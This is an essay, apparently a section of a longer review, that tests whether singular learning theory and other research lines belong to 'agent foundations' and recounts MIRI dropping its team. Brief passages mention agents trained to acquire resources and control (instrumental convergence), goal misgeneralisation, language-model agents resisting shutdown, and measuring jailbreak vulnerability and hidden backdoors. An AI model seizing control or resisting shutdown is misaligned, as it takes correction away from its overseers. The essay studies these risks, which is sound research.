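In an early study, Hoogland and colleagues followed a language model of about 3 million parameters through 50,000 steps of training on ordinary text. The model had two layers of eight attention heads each, which are the parts that use information from earlier words. Changes in the estimated coefficient marked distinct stages in the model's development. The method could therefore find stages that nobody had designed into a network, though this model was tiny even by the standards of the time. Timaeus reported in its review of 2024 that it had extended its main techniques to models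 with billions of parameters, and that this had removed its chief worry about whether the techniques were practical. That was probably too optimistic, given what Ji and colleagues later found about sampling.

As the work grew, the term "developmental interpretability" became vague, much as "agent foundations" had, and people began to use it for any study of how networks change during training. In 2025 Hoogland asked them to use "interpretability-over-time" for this broader research, which predates Timaeus and doesn't need singular learning theory. He kept the original term for a method with three steps. Researchers first replace ordinary training, which is easy to run but hard to analyse, with an ideal Bayesian learner. They then use singular learning theory to make predictions about that learner and design measurements. Finally, they try both on real training. He added that the tools had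 also become useful beyond studying development, including for controlling what a network learns.

In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compared AI with the steam engine, which people used, sometimes disastrously, before they had a science of it. Altair's precedent for agent foundations was the theory of computation, which he thought had come before computers. Researchers who expect AI to repeat the steam engine's history have good reason to experiment on existing systems, as those at Timaeus constantly do.

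Timaeus's leaders have since founded Resolution, a non-profit originally called Sequent, with researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, they want stronger grounds for confidence that it will turn out well. Singular learning theory is one of their several bets on theory and experiment.

### Tracing and shaping what a network learns

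Most of the recent results concern the link between training data and internal structure. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked which training examples are responsible for a particular prediction. The standard method inverts a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, but in a singular model that matrix has no inverse, so researchers usually use approximations. Kreer and colleagues instead vary the weights randomly, as in the estimate of λ, and record how the loss on each example changes. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, training more on one should improve the model on the other.

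In Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, this method linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". These pairs are sensible, but a better test is to retrain a model without some of its data and check the method's predictions. On a small image classifier, the method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation, but took about five times as long. It did worse when Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter language model, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. On the largest models it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, but retraining those models was impractical, so the method's speed is better established than its accuracy.

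A related quantity, the susceptibility, measures how much one part of a network would change if the training data contained slightly more of some pattern. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) plots 780,000 lists of susceptibilities from Pythia-14M, one for each word or word fragment in its context. The lists fall into recognisable clusters, such as sentence openings, pieces of mathematics and code-like punctuation. Wang and Murfet report that half of these clusters match features that a quite different technique, the sparse autoencoder, found in a somewhat larger model. This agreement is good evidence that the clusters aren't just a product of the method.

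Wang and Murfet then reverse the calculation, a method they call patterning. Let χ be a table of susceptibilities, with a row for each measured part of the network and a column for each kind of data. A small change *dh* in the data changes the measurements by dμ = χ dh. Solving this equation for *dh* gives the change in the data that would produce a desired change in the network.

Wang and Murfet first tried it on the 3-million-parameter model from Hoogland's study. The model's induction circuit lets it continue repeated phrases. For example, after "the cat" has appeared once, the model expects "cat" when it next reads "the". They used susceptibilities to find the words most closely tied to this circuit, then retrained the model, giving those words different weights. When they gave the words no weight, the circuit barely formed. When they gave them four times the normal weight, it formed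 sooner, and the models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

Their second experiment tests the theory more directly. They trained small networks to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, but left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network can then get every training example right either by learning the proper rule or by just checking that the numbers are equal. According to the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner should favour whichever rule has the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet looked for extra training strings that both rules classify in the same way but that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's.

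They trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on the strings left out of training. A score of 1 means that a network has learned nesting, and a score of 0 means that it only compares the totals. Networks trained on the original data averaged 0.31. With strings meant to make nesting more complex, the average fell to 0.004, and all 100 networks learned to compare totals. With strings meant to make comparing totals more complex, the average rose to 0.497.

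The first of these changes gave a very clear result. The second worked in the intended direction, but not for the intended reason. The extra strings were supposed to raise the coefficient of the equal-numbers rule, but they lowered the coefficients of both rules, with a larger drop for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a method based on very small ones. The difference between the coefficients still predicted what the networks would learn, but the attempt to control each coefficient separately failed. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the method to a problem that developers face. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, can pick up biases such as a preference for long answers, and the paper reweights the training examples to remove such a bias.

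Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, provide a check from outside Timaeus. They took Pythia-1B at 154 points in its training and, by switching parts off, identified a circuit that helps it to match brackets. They then measured the geometry of the loss around each of the model's 144 attention heads and other components. If the theory's advocates are right, a component should become more tightly constrained as it becomes more important to the task. It did, with a correlation of 0.51, but most of this came from a trend that all the components shared. The correlation also used an ordinary measure, the total curvature of the loss, rather than the learning coefficient. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the coefficient, was more specific to individual components, but it didn't follow the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. Geometry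 and function are therefore linked, but more loosely than one would hope, and ordinary curvature accounts for much of the link.

### From predictors to agents

All of this work concerns systems that predict or classify. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extends the theory to systems that act. It opens with the question of what determines the kinds of agents that reinforcement learning produces. Four of its five authors work at Timaeus.

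In their version, a parameter setting gives a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Regret replaces loss, and is the best policy's average reward minus the reward that this policy earns. A data point is one complete run through the environment. Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy formula still holds, with regret in the first term and a learning coefficient calculated from the regret in the second. A Bayesian learner should therefore move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, and it may do so in jumps. The proof assumes that no run can turn out better than the best policy's average from the same starting point. This holds for a maze, but it fails in most environments where luck matters, such as a casino, so the theorem doesn't yet cover those.

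They tested the prediction with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In a large share of the training runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. The mouse usually learned in three stages. At first it moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner and ate the cheese if it could on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. In 25 networks trained with the same settings, the average estimated coefficient was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. At each transition, regret fell sharply while the coefficient jumped.

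If a developer stopped training in the second stage, the mouse would seek the corner, although the reward was always for cheese. Safety researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and often attribute it to too little training or poorly chosen data. That is right in a sense, but Elliott and colleagues explain it more exactly. The mouse may keep the wrong goal because the policy for the right one is more complex, and it will do so as long as the difference in complexity outweighs the difference in regret. Taking the estimates for the two stages at face value, if the corner-seeking policy had only 0.01 more regret, a Bayesian learner would need about 250,000 runs before it favoured the cheese-seeking policy.

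They also suggest a new reason to expect instrumental convergence. An agent trained in very many environments could learn a separate strategy for each, or it could learn to acquire resources and control in all of them. The second policy might do worse in every environment, but training could still favor it because it is so much simpler. This is a conjecture, and the mouse experiments don't test it. But unlike Leventov's proposal, it identifies a measurable quantity, since one could train both kinds of policy and compare their coefficients.

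The result looks a lot like a selection theorem, with Bayesian learning as the selection process. It identifies which policies learning favors as experience accumulates. Like the results about long-run betting, it is reliable only for large amounts of experience, and Elliott and colleagues note that the terms it leaves out can matter when there is little. It also doesn't describe the internal workings of the favored policies. Richens and colleagues show that a competent agent must carry a model of its world, while Elliott and colleagues show only that learning may not favor a more successful policy until there is enough data to outweigh its complexity. Their theorem doesn't distinguish an agent that plans from one that follows a habit, such as always moving left.

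The learning coefficient could still help with the agent structure problem, because it depends on how a network is built as well as on what it does. In the third stage, the mouse's behaviour barely changed, but the coefficient slowly fell as the network came to represent the same policy more simply. The theorems about world models can't capture that kind of difference. A giant lookup table should have an enormous coefficient, since each entry that affects the reward has to be right, so a Bayesian learner would normally favour a planner that performs equally well. This is a way to rule out the table without just declaring it too big. It doesn't rule out a system made of thousands of overlapping rules of thumb, because nobody has proved that such a system has a higher coefficient than a planner.

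### Objections

The theory's ideal Bayesian learner considers every possible parameter setting at once, while a real network is trained in small steps from its current setting. In a comment on John Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan*, a reader explained why this might matter. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all of them are in place. Training in small steps can then find it only by chance, because partial progress doesn't lower the loss. If the same solution can be built in chunks of 50 parts, each of which lowers the loss a little, training can find one chunk at a time. If each extra part doubled the length of a search, the first case would take about 10³⁰¹ steps and the second about 2 × 10¹⁶. A learner that considers every setting at once doesn't have this difficulty, so the free energy formula doesn't distinguish the two cases.

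The reader concluded that what a network can learn depends mostly on how wide the passages between solutions are, and less on how wide the solutions are. They hadn't worked out the mathematics, but they cited a known example in which a network has to learn whether an odd number of a hidden set of digits are 1s. A network that has identified most of the set still does no better than guessing, and training takes so long that in practice it fails.

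Timaeus's researchers acknowledge the gap, with Wang and Murfet calling the correspondence between ordinary training and Bayesian learning a hypothesis with some support, and Elliott and colleagues listing it as an open problem. One partial answer is to use the theory locally. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point that training passes through as a separate small Bayesian model. This justifies measuring a network at its current point in training, but it doesn't predict where training will go next. Another answer is that whenever a network's behaviour changes suddenly in training, there should be a Bayesian phase transition between the same two solutions, even if it happens at a different time. The mouse experiments fit this idea but also show its limits, because with some settings the mouse skipped the second stage.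 For now, the theory is more useful for measuring a network than for predicting how training will change it.

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, made a different criticism on LessWrong in 2023. He argued that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise well, or succeed on examples they haven't seen. The free energy formula implies that a learner will favour functions with a low coefficient. Those functions will predict well only if they resemble the real world, and whether they do depends on the design of the network, which the theory takes as given. Watanabe's formula would still hold for a model designed so that absurd functions had the most redundant parameters, but that model would generalise terribly.

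This is right about the formula, but it matters less if researchers use the coefficient as an instrument. In the bracket experiment, they could measure which rule was simpler for the network without having to know in advance. But a theory of agency built on this work would need what Skalse found missing. For example, to say that training tends to produce planners, researchers would have to explain why planning has a low coefficient in the networks people actually build.

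Phase transitions may also be too rare for the original agenda to rely on them so heavily. When the founders of Timaeus announced it, they said the strongest criticism they knew of was that nobody had established how common these transitions are. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that many people call any sudden drop in the loss a phase transition, although a network that learns several connected parts at once can produce the same curve without one. The later work relies less on phase transitions, because susceptibilities and data attribution can be useful even if a network changes smoothly.

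### The theory as a tool

The theory may have a role in agent foundations through Wentworth's programme, even if it doesn't mention agents. In his 2025 update he wrote that singular learning theory, or something like it, "is probably a necessary foundational tool" for his mind-first approach, the search for natural abstractions inside trained networks. He thinks it gives the right mental picture of what it means for a network to learn something, though he says anyone who only wants that picture would do better to watch a video than to read much of the theory. He also says it doesn't answer his main question of how networks represent the structure of their environment.

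This endorsement is real but limited. A subject can need a tool that isn't part of it, as economics needs calculus. And Wentworth wants the theory for its account of learning, which would help him just as much if the networks he studied had no goals and took no actions.

### Material for the four tests

By the question test, Watanabe's theory is about statistical models in general. It involves agents only when someone applies it to a model whose outputs are actions. Elliott and colleagues did this, and their opening question is clearly about agents, but most of the other research is about how structure forms in networks of any kind. Researchers outside the group tend to classify it that way too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, includes the local learning coefficient among that field's methods.

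The free energy formula and its extension to reinforcement learning are theorems with stated conditions. The claims about real networks depend on experiments and on the unproved link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training. Kreer and colleagues add that nobody has a rigorous way to choose the sampling settings, although these settings partly define the quantity being measured.

Timaeus named several safety uses for the theory when it advertised for researchers in 2025: measuring how easily someone could undo a model's safety training, how vulnerable the model is to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards), and whether it contains a hidden backdoor. The work on biased reward models applies the theory to an existing part of alignment training. The bracket and mouse experiments are toy versions of a central alignment problem, in which two systems look equally good in training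 but have learned different things.

Watanabe and the statisticians who calculate exact coefficients had no connection with the group that founded agent foundations, but Timaeus does. It began as an AI safety organisation and announced much of its work on the Alignment Forum, and Murfet gave up a tenured post to apply the theory to alignment. Timaeus researchers also publish at mainstream machine learning conferences. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) cites papers on susceptibilities from both the International Conference on Learning Representations and the International Conference on Machine Learning.

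## How the four tests sort the four lines

Each of the four lines clearly passes at least one test. None passes all four, and none fails more than one.

| Research line | Question | Rigor | Relevance | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | **Partly.** It asks when different minds form the same concepts, which is one component of agency | **Partly.** The translation theorem has a proof, but universality is an empirical conjecture | **Partly.** Wentworth has a plan for using shared concepts, but nobody has carried it out | **Yes.** Its researchers, forums and motives come from the alignment community |
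| Selection theorems | **Yes.** It asks what structure successful agents must have | **Yes.** The recent papers prove their main claims | **Partly.** Researchers have recovered world models in toy environments but not yet used them to check plans | **Partly.** It began on LessWrong, but its strongest theorems came from Google DeepMind |
| Active inference | **Yes.** It asks how an agent perceives, learns and chooses | **Partly.** The definitions are exact, but the derivation of the general principle is in dispute | **Partly.** There are several proposals for alignment and no tested method | **No.** Most of its people, venues and motives come from neuroscience |
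| Singular learning theory | **No.** It asks how statistical models learn, and agents are one application | **Partly.** The free energy formula is a theorem, but claims about real networks rest on experiments | **Yes.** Researchers have applied it to biased reward models | **Partly.** Timaeus comes from AI safety, but Watanabe's theory doesn't |

### Verdicts a reader could dispute

Natural abstractions falls short of a "yes" on the question test because its question concerns only one component of agency, and its main theorem is about two predictors with no goals. A "yes" might still be defensible, since the first confusion listed on the LessWrong tag page is how a mind can reason about a world too large to consider in full, and one suggestion there is to look at what abstractions such a mind would use. The verdict would become "yes" if someone used natural latents to define an agent or a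 goal.

Selection theorems get a "yes" on rigor because the recent papers prove what they claim, which is only that competent agents carry certain information about their environments. If the agent structure problem is the main question, the verdict should be "partly", because that problem has no general theorem.

Active inference's "yes" on the question test applies to its method for modelling agents. The free energy principle, which also covers rocks, would get "partly". Biehl and colleagues point out that researchers can use the method without the principle. If the method made no sense without it, "partly" would be the right verdict for the whole line.

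The "no" for active inference on the community test is harder to defend. Kulveit and Leventov would easily pass if their work were judged as a separate line. The verdict is based on the much larger body of research that neuroscientists began for their own reasons and still publish in their own venues. Singular learning theory also began elsewhere, but an organisation founded for AI safety now does much of the research that applies it to neural networks. If a count of recent active inference papers showed that a similar share came from people worried about AI, the verdict should change to "partly".

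Singular learning theory gets a "no" on the question test because the learning in Watanabe's theory is mostly what happens to a network before anyone uses it. That learning may produce an agent, but it isn't something the agent does. Many readers will still find the "no" too harsh, because learning is a component of agency. Selection theorems also concern processes that produce agents, but their conclusions are about the agents. *Developmental Interpretability*, a set of course notes, treats agent foundations as a separate topic from the study of how networks change in training, though course notes are weak evidence. A proof that learning favours policies that plan rather than follow habits would be a result about how agents work, and would justify a "partly".

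The theory gets a "yes" on relevance because of the work on reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. A sceptic could reply that reweighting training data is a standard technique, and that Ji and colleagues found ordinary curvature accounted for much of the link between geometry and function. The verdict should fall to "partly" if someone removes the same biases equally well without the theory's measurements.

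### What each test lets in and keeps out

A slime mould in a maze sends tubes down every path, then withdraws from the dead ends until it has found the shortest route to food. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, uses this single-celled organism to show how differently the sciences treat agency. Developmental biologists see parts of the organism pursuing local goals and coordinating with their neighbours. Cognitive scientists would probably not call it an agent, because it has no memory system and no representation of a goal. Control theorists need only an equation for the density ρᵢ of living material in each tube,

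dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ (ρⱼ − ρᵢ),

where ρᵢ* is the tube's target density, α is the strength of the correction towards that target, and β is the rate of flow from neighbouring tubes. A tube that is 4 units below its target, with one neighbour 2 units denser than itself, gains material at the rate 4α + 2β. No term in the equation stands for the maze or for a plan.

The biologist and the control theorist both ask how a goal-seeking system works, so they pass the **question** test. So do economists who model how people reason about each other's choices. Some of this overlap is welcome, given Wentworth's interest in bacteria and markets, but a test that would count much of economics as agent foundations is too broad to define the field.

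Hallgren also argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that describing something as an agent is a modelling strategy that people choose because it helps them predict what the thing will do. If he is right, the question of what agents are may have a different answer for each purpose, and two fields could both pass the test without sharing a question.

All of mathematics passes the **rigor** test, including number theory, which has nothing to do with agents. One way to avoid this is to build rigor into the definition of an agent. *Applied Agent Foundations*, a course guide from the Moonshot Alignment Program, defines an agent as a mathematical construct that can learn or make decisions in a provable way, such as a logical inductor. This definition excludes number theory, but also bacteria, people and language models, which a theory of agents ought to explain.

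"Embedded Agents" also fails this test because it sets out its problems informally, even though it is one of the field's central texts. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* (2025) suggests why. Researchers have to choose definitions and axioms before they can prove a theorem, and the post argues that they choose them through thought experiments. It describes agent foundations as at that stage, and expresses doubt that "agent" will turn out to be the right object to define.

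Most safety engineering passes the **relevance** test. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises 800 links, and most of the researchers whose work it links to could describe how that work might make AI systems safer. The review counts 24 research agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 that address corrigibility. A filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot does better on this test than logical induction, because developers can already use it.

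The **community** test can separate two theorems that belong together. Cifuentes, in Altair's group, extended the theorem about general agents that Richens and colleagues proved at Google DeepMind, and the extension passes the test more easily than the original. If each theorem had been proved at the other's institution, the verdicts would be reversed, even with the same proofs. The test also doesn't depend on content. *Abstractions are not Natural* does well because it came out of an agent foundations fellowship, and it would do well whatever its subject.

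### Resemblance to central examples

Every test has faults, so one could combine them by requiring a line to pass all four, any one, or both the question and relevance tests. One could also judge a line by how closely it resembles work that everyone accepts as agent foundations, such as logical induction.

This last idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asks in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) what all games have in common. Many have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Patience has only one player. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Wittgenstein finds no feature that all games share, only "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing". He calls these similarities family resemblances, because relatives may resemble each other in build, temperament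 or facial features without all sharing any one of them.

Wittgenstein thinks the concept of number works this way too. People call something a number because it is directly related to some things they already call numbers, and through those indirectly related to the rest. He compares this to spinning a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, even if no fibre runs the whole length.

Singular learning theory and logical induction have little in common directly, but selection theorems connect them. Wentworth views logical induction as a kind of selection theorem, and the result by Elliott and colleagues about which policies learning favours looks like another. But a chain of connections like this has no obvious end, since logical induction is also related to betting markets, and betting markets to the rest of finance.

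Philosophers of art have tried to make the idea more precise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* describes two attempts. On the first, something is art if it resembles certain model artworks in the right way. Critics reply that everything resembles everything else in some respect. Specifying which respect matters turns the account into an ordinary definition. The account also needs a reason for choosing those models, and that reason, rather than the resemblance, may decide what counts as art. For agent foundations, choosing logical induction as the model favours research that proves results, while choosing "Embedded Agents" favours research that raises questions.

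The second attempt is a cluster account, which lists typical properties of art. No single property is necessary, but having enough of them is sufficient. Berys Gaut's list has ten, including originality, skill, expressing emotion and belonging to an established artistic form. Critics object that such a list is just a long definition with many alternatives. They also point out that nobody can tell whether a work belongs to an established artistic form without already knowing what art is, a flaw the community test shares.

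*Family resemblances and criteria* argues that both Wittgenstein's supporters and his critics have misread him as saying that resemblance creates a family. Relatives resemble each other because they are a family, and a father passes his name to his son even if the son is quite unlike him. In a research field, the equivalent of descent would be one line growing out of another's problems. Natural abstractions would then belong because Wentworth took up the subject to understand agency. Active inference wouldn't, however many concepts it shares with alignment research, because it developed separately. This is the best defence of the community test, since it relies on the history of the ideas instead of on employers and forums. It still doesn't explain why descent should matter when two independent theories have the same content.

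### Running the rules

The table below counts "partly" as a pass under the rule that requires all four tests and the rule that requires both question and relevance. If only "yes" counted, each of these rules would exclude all four disputed lines and also logical induction, which is one of the field's best results, so they would be too strict. Under the rule that accepts any one test, a line needs at least one "yes".

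For resemblance, a cluster rule gives one point for each "yes" and half a point for each "partly". Logical induction scores 3 out of 4, and a cut-off of 2.5 allows a line to be slightly less typical than logical induction.

| Rule | Logical induction | Natural abstractions | Selection theorems | Active inference | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tests | In | In | In | Out | Out |
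| Any one test | In | In | In | In | In |
| Question and relevance | In | In | In | In | Out |
| Resemblance | In (3) | In (2.5) | In (3) | Out (2) | Out (2) |

Logical induction, natural abstractions and selection theorems count as agent foundations under all four tests. Active inference passes two, and singular learning theory passes only one. That test is the weakest, because it also admits number theory and program verification. Without it, singular learning theory never qualifies, and only active inference's status still depends on which test is used.

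Each exclusion depends on one cell of the verdict table. If active inference's only "no", on the community test, became "partly", its score would rise to 2.5 and it would count as agent foundations under every rule. The same would happen to singular learning theory if its "no" on the question test became "partly". Most of the disagreement about these two lines is therefore about whether a minority of alignment researchers is enough to tie a neuroscience theory to the community, and whether learning counts as a component of agency.

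Natural abstractions is closer to exclusion than its row of "ins" suggests. It only just reaches the 2.5 points needed under the resemblance rule, so changing its community verdict to "partly" would exclude it. Selection theorems could lose half a point and still be included.

Requiring work to pass both the question and relevance tests has an advantage over the other rules, because each test excludes much of what the other wrongly admits. The relevance test excludes slime mould biology, which has no route to an alignment problem, and the question test excludes a chatbot filter, which doesn't address what agents are. The two tests together still admit too much. An experiment on whether language-model agents resist being switched off would pass both, but few people would call it foundations. Also requiring a rating of at least "partly" on rigor would exclude purely empirical studies like this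 one without changing any of the five verdicts.

A rule can also allow for degrees. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) proposes such a rule for the word "agent". A system must meet some minimum requirements and is then described along several dimensions, such as autonomy and the complexity of its goals. Similarly, a line of research could count as agent foundations if it scores at least "partly" on the question test, and the other tests could show how central it is. Active inference would then belong, though less centrally than selection theorems, and slime mould biology would be at the edge of the field.

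### Tools and members

Some of the dispute may come from counting a field's tools as part of the field. Biologists use probability theory, for example, but it isn't part of biology. Watanabe's free energy formula is similar, since it would be just as true if there were no agents. On this view, agent foundations researchers can need singular learning theory without it being part of agent foundations. Pearl's Markov blankets are another such tool.

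But if being a tool were enough to exclude a line, agent foundations would also lose much of the mathematics that clearly belongs to it. Logical induction is a tool in this sense, since a theory of agents needs some account of how they reason about mathematics. Natural latents are also tools in this sense.

One could reply that a tool becomes part of a field when researchers make or rebuild it for the field's own problems. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors for a problem on MIRI's agenda. Watanabe developed his theory for statistics, but Elliott and colleagues proved a new version of the formula for policies. This rule would count their extension as part of agent foundations and the original formula as only a tool. That seems right, but it means that only part of singular learning theory belongs to the field.

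A tool can also belong in a looser sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that people call both Socrates and his diet healthy, but the diet is healthy only because of what it does for someone like Socrates. "Agent foundations" could work the same way, covering a core of research about agents and also the theories that help that research. Two people could then agree on every fact about singular learning theory and still disagree about whether it is agent foundations, because one uses the term only for the core and the other includes whatever supports it.

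### Judging papers instead of lines

If a line can split in two, it may be better to judge each paper separately. Elliott and colleagues ask what kinds of agents reinforcement learning produces, so their paper passes the question test even though singular learning theory as a whole doesn't. Kreer and colleagues trace a model's predictions back to its training examples, so their paper fails it. An average of the two results would describe neither paper. Selection theorems is similarly mixed. Wentworth's question about the structure of agents is central, but the Kelly criterion came from research on betting, not from an attempt to explain what an agent is.

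Philosophers of art have had the same argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lopes proposed first defining the separate artforms and what makes an activity an artform, then defining an artwork as a work in one of them. A critic replied that people can tell whether an activity is an artform only if they already recognise some of its products as art. The reply supports judging papers first, because nobody could decide whether singular learning theory is agent foundations without looking at what its papers are about.

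Papers are difficult to judge separately because some make sense only as parts of a larger project. Read alone, *Natural Latents* is about when one variable in a probability model must be a function of another, and someone unfamiliar with Wentworth's plan might classify it as statistics. Altair's example of a ball rolling down a hill would look like elementary physics to a reader who didn't know he was trying to define optimisation. Relevance is especially hard to judge from one paper, because a theorem may help with an alignment problem only when combined with several results that other people haven't proved yet. Judging papers separately would also reward researchers for adding a paragraph about agents to an introduction.

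Judging individual papers therefore works best when some of a line's papers address a distinct question, as the recent reinforcement learning work in singular learning theory does. It works badly for natural abstractions, because the case for relevance is spread over years of posts.

### Whether the field needs a sharp boundary

Wittgenstein would probably have found much of this unnecessary. He says nobody has drawn a boundary around the concept of a game, yet people use the word without trouble. They can draw one "for a special purpose", just as they can define a pace as 75 centimetres, but people could measure a garden in paces before anyone defined one. The logician Gottlob Frege held that an area with vague boundaries isn't an area at all. Wittgenstein asks in reply whether a blurred photograph of a person isn't still a picture of a person, and whether a blurred picture isn't sometimes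 exactly what one needs.

Agent foundations also seems to manage without a precise definition. Nayebi built on Wentworth's idea of selection theorems, and neither had to decide whether the result was agent foundations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most classes outside mathematics have borderline cases, which is a reason to prefer definitions that allow for them. A definition of agent foundations that clearly included or excluded active inference would obscure a real disagreement about whether it belongs.

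The case for a boundary is that it would make progress easier to judge. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* argues that the field's goal is so remote that no result makes people feel closer to it. Nobody has shown that the goal is impossible either, so researchers just fail and give up. A loose boundary makes this worse, because it lets the field's supporters choose what to count. The field has done well since 2024 if all four lines belong, with several theorems about world models and a way to shape what networks learn, but it has done much less if only MIRI's agenda belongs. According to the LessWrong tag page, there is still no clear way to formalise the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which Soares and Fallenstein discussed in 2014. Supporters could also protect the field's record by deciding that a line which failed was never part of it.

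Even a wrong boundary might help by giving people something to correct. In an exchange that the anonymous commenter quoted under Altair's post on LessWrong, Villiam imagines two groups of early astronomers. One insists that planets move in circles, and the other that their motion is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group is wrong, but Villiam expects its successors to find the right answer, while the second group has no reason to keep looking. Richard Ngo replies that this works for planets because their motion is easy to formalise. People who study happiness or start-ups make progress by experiment, and a group devoted to elegant equations might waste years on them. We don't yet know which of these cases agency resembles, so the astronomy analogy is at best a weak argument for an early definition.

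The argument about progress is better, but it supports a fixed list of problems more than a rule for which people and papers count. A proof that solved the shutdown problem would be progress whether it came from MIRI, a neuroscience department or a statistician who had never heard of alignment. Someone still has to choose the list, and that choice could restart the dispute, but in practice the list has been fairly stable. Five of the six topics that Soares and Fallenstein set out in 2014 are still on the tag page's list in 2026, with only value learning missing.

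## What the label changes for funding and audience

Researchers can do good work without settling who belongs to their field, but a funder has to choose among applicants. Gieryn (1983) studied practical choices of this kind in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. He pointed out that while philosophers and sociologists were still arguing about whether science could be defined, education administrators put chemistry in the curriculum and left out alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funded some physicists but no psychics.

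Gieryn calls the way scientists defend such lines boundary-work. They describe science by the characteristics that distinguish it from a particular rival, partly to win authority and money and partly to keep governments out of their affairs. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more public support for science, stressed its useful facts when he compared it with religion, but stressed pure theory when he compared it with engineering, because engineers were already producing useful things. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of bad faith, because science includes both useful facts and pure theory.

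Boundary-work can exclude people from a field that still adopts some of their ideas. Anatomists in early 19th-century Edinburgh refused to treat phrenology, the study of character through the shape of the skull, as a science. Its local advocate, George Combe, failed to get the university's chair of logic and couldn't form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Scientists still took some phrenological ideas into physiological psychology. Gieryn expected specialists within science to use boundary-work against each other in the same way.

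Names can also bring people together. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, describe labels that cover many research areas and connect them to something the public or politicians want. Their main example is nanotechnology. In the 1990s, many of the scientists involved were happy to call their work materials science or supramolecular chemistry. After President Clinton announced a national nanotechnology initiative in 2000, other countries hurried to match the funding and research institutes renamed themselves. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

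The money later came with conditions. One publicly funded Dutch consortium could describe its work as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to relate much of its research to energy, water, health and food, and faced political pressure to spend 15% of its budget on risk-related questions. Eric Drexler, the best-known early promoter of the term "nanotechnology", had used it since the 1980s for his vision of molecular manufacturing, but once the label attracted serious funding, mainstream researchers dismissed that vision as science fiction.

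"Agent foundations" resembles an umbrella term, since it covers several kinds of theory and connects them to a promise of safer AI. But no funder has put large sums behind the term, as Clinton's initiative did for "nanotechnology". Large sums go instead to work labelled "AI safety" or "alignment", and agent foundations is one of many specialities under those labels.

### MIRI gives up its team

MIRI, the institute that gave agent foundations its name, stopped funding the research in 2024. According to its strategy update that year, agent foundations was its focus from 2013 until 2017, when the emphasis moved to a more engineering-heavy programme. Nate Soares wrote in December 2020 that the newer programme had "largely failed". Over the next two years, the agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

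In 2023 MIRI's leaders gave policy and communications priority over research. They thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the longer run, and suggested using its agent foundations experience to produce theoretical frameworks that could support regulation, which would have given much the same expertise a new audience.

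In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of research would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as a separate group that used MIRI's legal and financial structure but raised its own restricted funds. They rejected both options, though they praised the team's work.

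A little over a month after losing his job, Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had not found any funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year discussing MIRI's decision, and later applying for grants and jobs. He set up a page where readers could pay him directly, but didn't expect it to become his main income.

Readers of the newsletter disagreed about whether the split was a mistake. One had drafted an open letter against it, but after talking to the team decided that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda. Another thought the split might help both sides, because MIRI could take more controversial positions and the researchers could approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics. If that's right, the research is held back partly by its association with MIRI.

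A third reader asked why an organisation calling for a pause in AI development wouldn't fund research to do during the pause. Someone speaking for MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and thought it was good on balance that agent foundations existed, but that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in the field to keep supporting it themselves. The strategy update adds that Soares and Yudkowsky believe people should find ways to enhance human thinking before they attempt technical alignment. On that view, agent foundations wouldn't be the next thing to fund even during a long pause.

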